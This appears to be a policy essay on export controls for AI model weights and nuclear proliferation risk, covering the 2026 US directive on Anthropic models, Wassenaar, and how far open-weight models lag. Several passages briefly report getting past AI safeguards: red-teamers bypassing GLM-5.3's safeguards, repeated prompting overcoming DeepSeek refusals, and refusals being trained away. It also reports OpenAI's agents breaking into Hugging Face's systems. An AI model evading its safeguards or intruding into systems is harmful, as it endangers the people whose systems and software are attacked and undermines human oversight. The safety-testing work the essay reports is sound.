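Weights are far easier to copy than the materials and equipment on the nuclear control lists. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be transferred in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. Material accounting works because stolen plutonium is missing from the store. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so inspectors have no equivalent check.

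The closest nuclear parallel is Zippe's published centrifuge reports, but their readers had to work out for themselves anything the reports left out. A model can answer follow-up questions, and anyone with the weights can retrain it on their own documents.

Finding the copies would also be very hard. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of up to eight H100s, and a weapons programme could run a large model on about that much hardware. The hardware needed for a given level of capability falls over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less.

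### The 2025 rule on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, better known for its limits on chips, created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The hypothetical model that takes 5,800 H100s three months to train would need about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of that threshold.

The classification did not cover published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being. Controlling them would also have raised a legal difficulty, because American courts had treated source code as protected speech in disputes over encryption exports in the 1990s. It is unsettled whether that protection extends to weights, which no human can read.

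The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, on the grounds that nobody would have much reason to steal them. How long a model stayed controlled therefore depended on how quickly open models improved. A closed model that needed a licence in January would no longer need one if somebody released a better open-weight model in April. Even if fully enforced, the rule would have controlled most models for only months.

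4E091 had no practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government went much further with a single company. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those on its own staff, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. This kind of "is-informed" letter lets the department tell one exporter privately that it needs a licence. The department has sent them fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

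Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

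The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A letter dated 30 June withdrew the controls entirely, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and access returned on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick citing the bureau's assessment of the current risk of the models reaching the wrong users.

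The order took effect almost immediately because Anthropic had kept the weights private. If the company had published them, the government could not have recalled them. But the order also cut off American customers, including people who used the models to secure software, and it did not affect open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Zhipu AI released the same month.

The policy that followed has a similar gap. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for leading models in early August but did not publish it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the framework has the government review certain closed models for cyber risk but does not so far cover open ones. If that is right,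 the review leaves out open models even though, unlike closed ones, they cannot be withdrawn after release.

### Is an answer an export?

The June letter treated use of a model over the internet as an export, which lawyers have questioned. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests the department may not have had it.

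Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model a controlled release. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so the government might claim that access gives away the technology. The essay draws an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and finds its legal authority plausible.

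Rozenshtein has also raised the possibility that an individual answer from a model could be a controlled export. American rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and detailed instructions for making a centrifuge rotor might qualify. Controlling answers would fit the nuclear problem better than banning a whole model, because it targets the harmful information. It would be difficult in practice, though, because a company can't apply for a licence for an answer the model hasn't produced yet. A separate Just Security article notes that the rules are built around discrete transfers of fixed information between known parties, while a model produces new text on demand for users who may be anonymous.

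Nuclear secrecy law is broader still. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design or the production of fissile material is secret from the moment it exists, whoever works it out, unless the government declassifies it. The law has been hard to enforce against people who never had access to secrets. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

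None of these legal theories helps much with an open-weight model running on a user's own computer. The model produces its answer in the country where the user wants it, so nobody exports the answer, and no company sees the question.

### The Wassenaar proposal

Allison and Herzog's proposal to bring some open-weight models under the Wassenaar Arrangement would at least address the publication of weights. SIPRI explains that states can already control an AI model as software or as technology. However, the general notes to Wassenaar's dual-use list exempt software and technology in the public domain. Members would have to change that exemption as well as add an entry for AI models, or a developer could escape the control by publishing the weights.

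Wassenaar's earlier attempt to control software took more than eight years to take effect in the United States. In December 2013 its members agreed to control tools for building and operating "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or change how it runs. The wording also covered some of the technical information that security researchers share across borders to get flaws fixed. When the United States proposed its own version in 2015, researchers and companies objected so strongly that the government went back to renegotiate. Members agreed in 2017 to exempt disclosing flaws and responding to attacks, and the American rule took effect in March 2022.

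A rule on weights would probably have the same problem, since a definition broad enough to catch a dangerous model could also catch ordinary research. Adding a technology to the Wassenaar control list can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. In the fast case of the Allison–Herzog model, enabling technology is close to its ceiling by then. Wassenaar's members also decide by consensus, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, and they include Russia. China is not a member, so the rule would not bind Chinese developers, who make the strongest open-weight models.

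### How far behind open models are

If governments don't restrict the publication of model weights, a closed model's abilities stay out of reach only until an open model matches them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag using an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. An open model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first public closed model that scored at least as high.

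Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November 2026. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so on that day the best open model was 93 days behind. The 64-day figure is more useful for judging restriction, because for those 64 days people could get this level of ability only from a company able to refuse them.

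The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December. Epoch AI put the average at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored as well on an Epoch AI cybersecurity index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the June version of the index, which combines about fifteen sets of tests, most of them about turning a software flaw into a working attack. The index puts the results on one scale so that models that took different tests can be compared.

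The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

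Public tests may make open models look closer to the leading models than they are, because developers can train on similar questions or on the answers. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Mozilla, which makes the open-source Firefox browser, fitted METR's data on task length in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and got a lag of about 4.4 months.

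| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of software task | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
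| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

None of these estimates covers nuclear engineering or companies' unreleased models, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. The lag for weapons work could be longer if that work depends on skills that developers rarely test, or shorter if general scientific ability is enough.

### Release, leaks and imitation

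A capability spreads most simply when its developer publishes it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama 2 for military use, which Meta's terms forbade. Meta could not stop them because they were running their own copy.

A clearer case of defenders getting a temporary head start began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. By mid-September Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. They work for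 Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Barry also ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity.

Keeping Mythos Preview closed therefore gave defenders roughly five months to fix software flaws. Sytsma thinks governments should use such a delay in this way. Doing the same against nuclear proliferation would be harder, because supplier governments cannot tighten controls on machine tools, and inspectors cannot gain access to a new country, as fast as a software company can fix a flaw.

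The best-known unauthorised releases are leaks by people who had legitimate access. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 an early version of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company blamed an employee of a customer. Developers can slow theft by limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, for example, a one-terabyte file would take nearly three years to get out. Anthropic announced similar limits in 2025. Such limits protect weights on the developer's own computers, but not a copy that a customer or partner already holds.

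Distillation doesn't require the weights. Anthropic has repeatedly accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of extracting its models' abilities this way, as Harvard Law Review notes. A developer can look for accounts that ask suspiciously many systematic questions, but their owners can open new ones, much as smugglers register new front companies. Filters on nuclear topics should still help, because a copied model can't learn directly from answers that the original refused to give. However, it could pick up general skill in physics and engineering from the original's other answers.

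### What a few months are worth

The Allison–Herzog model gives a rough estimate of the lag's effect. If everything that helps proliferators had to wait for open-weight models, and these arrived three to seven months after closed ones, the whole curve for enabling technology would shift later by the same amount. In the fast case, proliferators would then overtake detectors after 1.3 to 1.7 years instead of 1.1. The large detection programme delays this crossing by about four months, so the two measures have about the same effect. With a constant attempt rate, R(10) falls from 0.40 to between 0.38 and 0.39. Combining the two measures lowers it to between 0.36 and 0.38.

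This estimate, like the earlier one for chip controls, overstates the benefit because much of what helps a proliferator doesn't depend on AI. The enabling-technology score may also already account for the lag, if it is meant to describe what proliferators can get. In that case, the example shows what governments would lose if every leading developer began publishing its weights, and a new restriction would help only if it lengthened the lag.

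An American ban on open weights might not lengthen the lag between open and closed models. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders, compared with 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Ergo disappeared, Kimi would still be the best downloadable model. If Chinese developers stopped publishing instead, the lag would grow from about three months to about six. An agreement that included China could therefore add about three months that a purely American rule could not, though this would lower R(10) by only about another 0.01. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

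### The argument over publishing weights

The case for open weights rests on benefits already visible. Users can run a model privately and adapt it, and its maker cannot later change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including work at AISI, requires access to the weights. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Open models are also cheap, which puts pressure on the prices of closed ones.

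Supporters also say open models help defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that tools that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because attackers can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Epoch AI has since reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

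The argument that open models help defenders is weaker for nuclear weapons. A software company can use the same model as its attackers to find and fix a flaw, but no model can repair the gap that a secret enrichment plant exploits. Inspectors would benefit modestly, because the IAEA handles confidential data that governments may not want on an American company's computers. An open-weight model would let the agency analyse that data on its own computers, though it would give a secret weapons programme the same privacy.

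Publishing fewer American open-weight models also carries a strategic risk, because many users would probably download Chinese ones instead, and Washington has no influence over their safeguards. A commentary in Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. These figures cover only one platform, whose customers are probably unusually willing to switch models.

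The main argument for limits on publishing weights is that publication is permanent. A developer cannot undo the release of a dangerous model, but if it delays release by six months for testing, it loses only those months of benefits. Users with their own copies escape monitoring and can often train away a model's tendency to refuse. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but complied after AISI asked again a few times. Holding back a model achieves little, though, if another developer has already published an equally capable one.

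Neither side has much evidence about nuclear weapons. Supporters of limits can show that open models soon acquire dangerous cyber abilities and have weak safeguards, but no published trial has found that an open-weight model helps anyone produce fissile material or build a bomb. Supporters of openness can note that no weapons programme is publicly known to have depended on such a model. This is only weakly reassuring, because a government running an open-weight model in secret would leave no record with the developer.

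Government laboratories could narrow the disagreement by testing open-weight models the way the National Nuclear Security Administration tested Claude. They would first need to remove the safeguards and retrain the models on nuclear engineering texts, since a weapons programme could do both. They would also need to finish before the weights are published, so developers would have to hand them over early. American developers might agree, but Chinese developers are unlikely to give an American weapons laboratory early access to their models.
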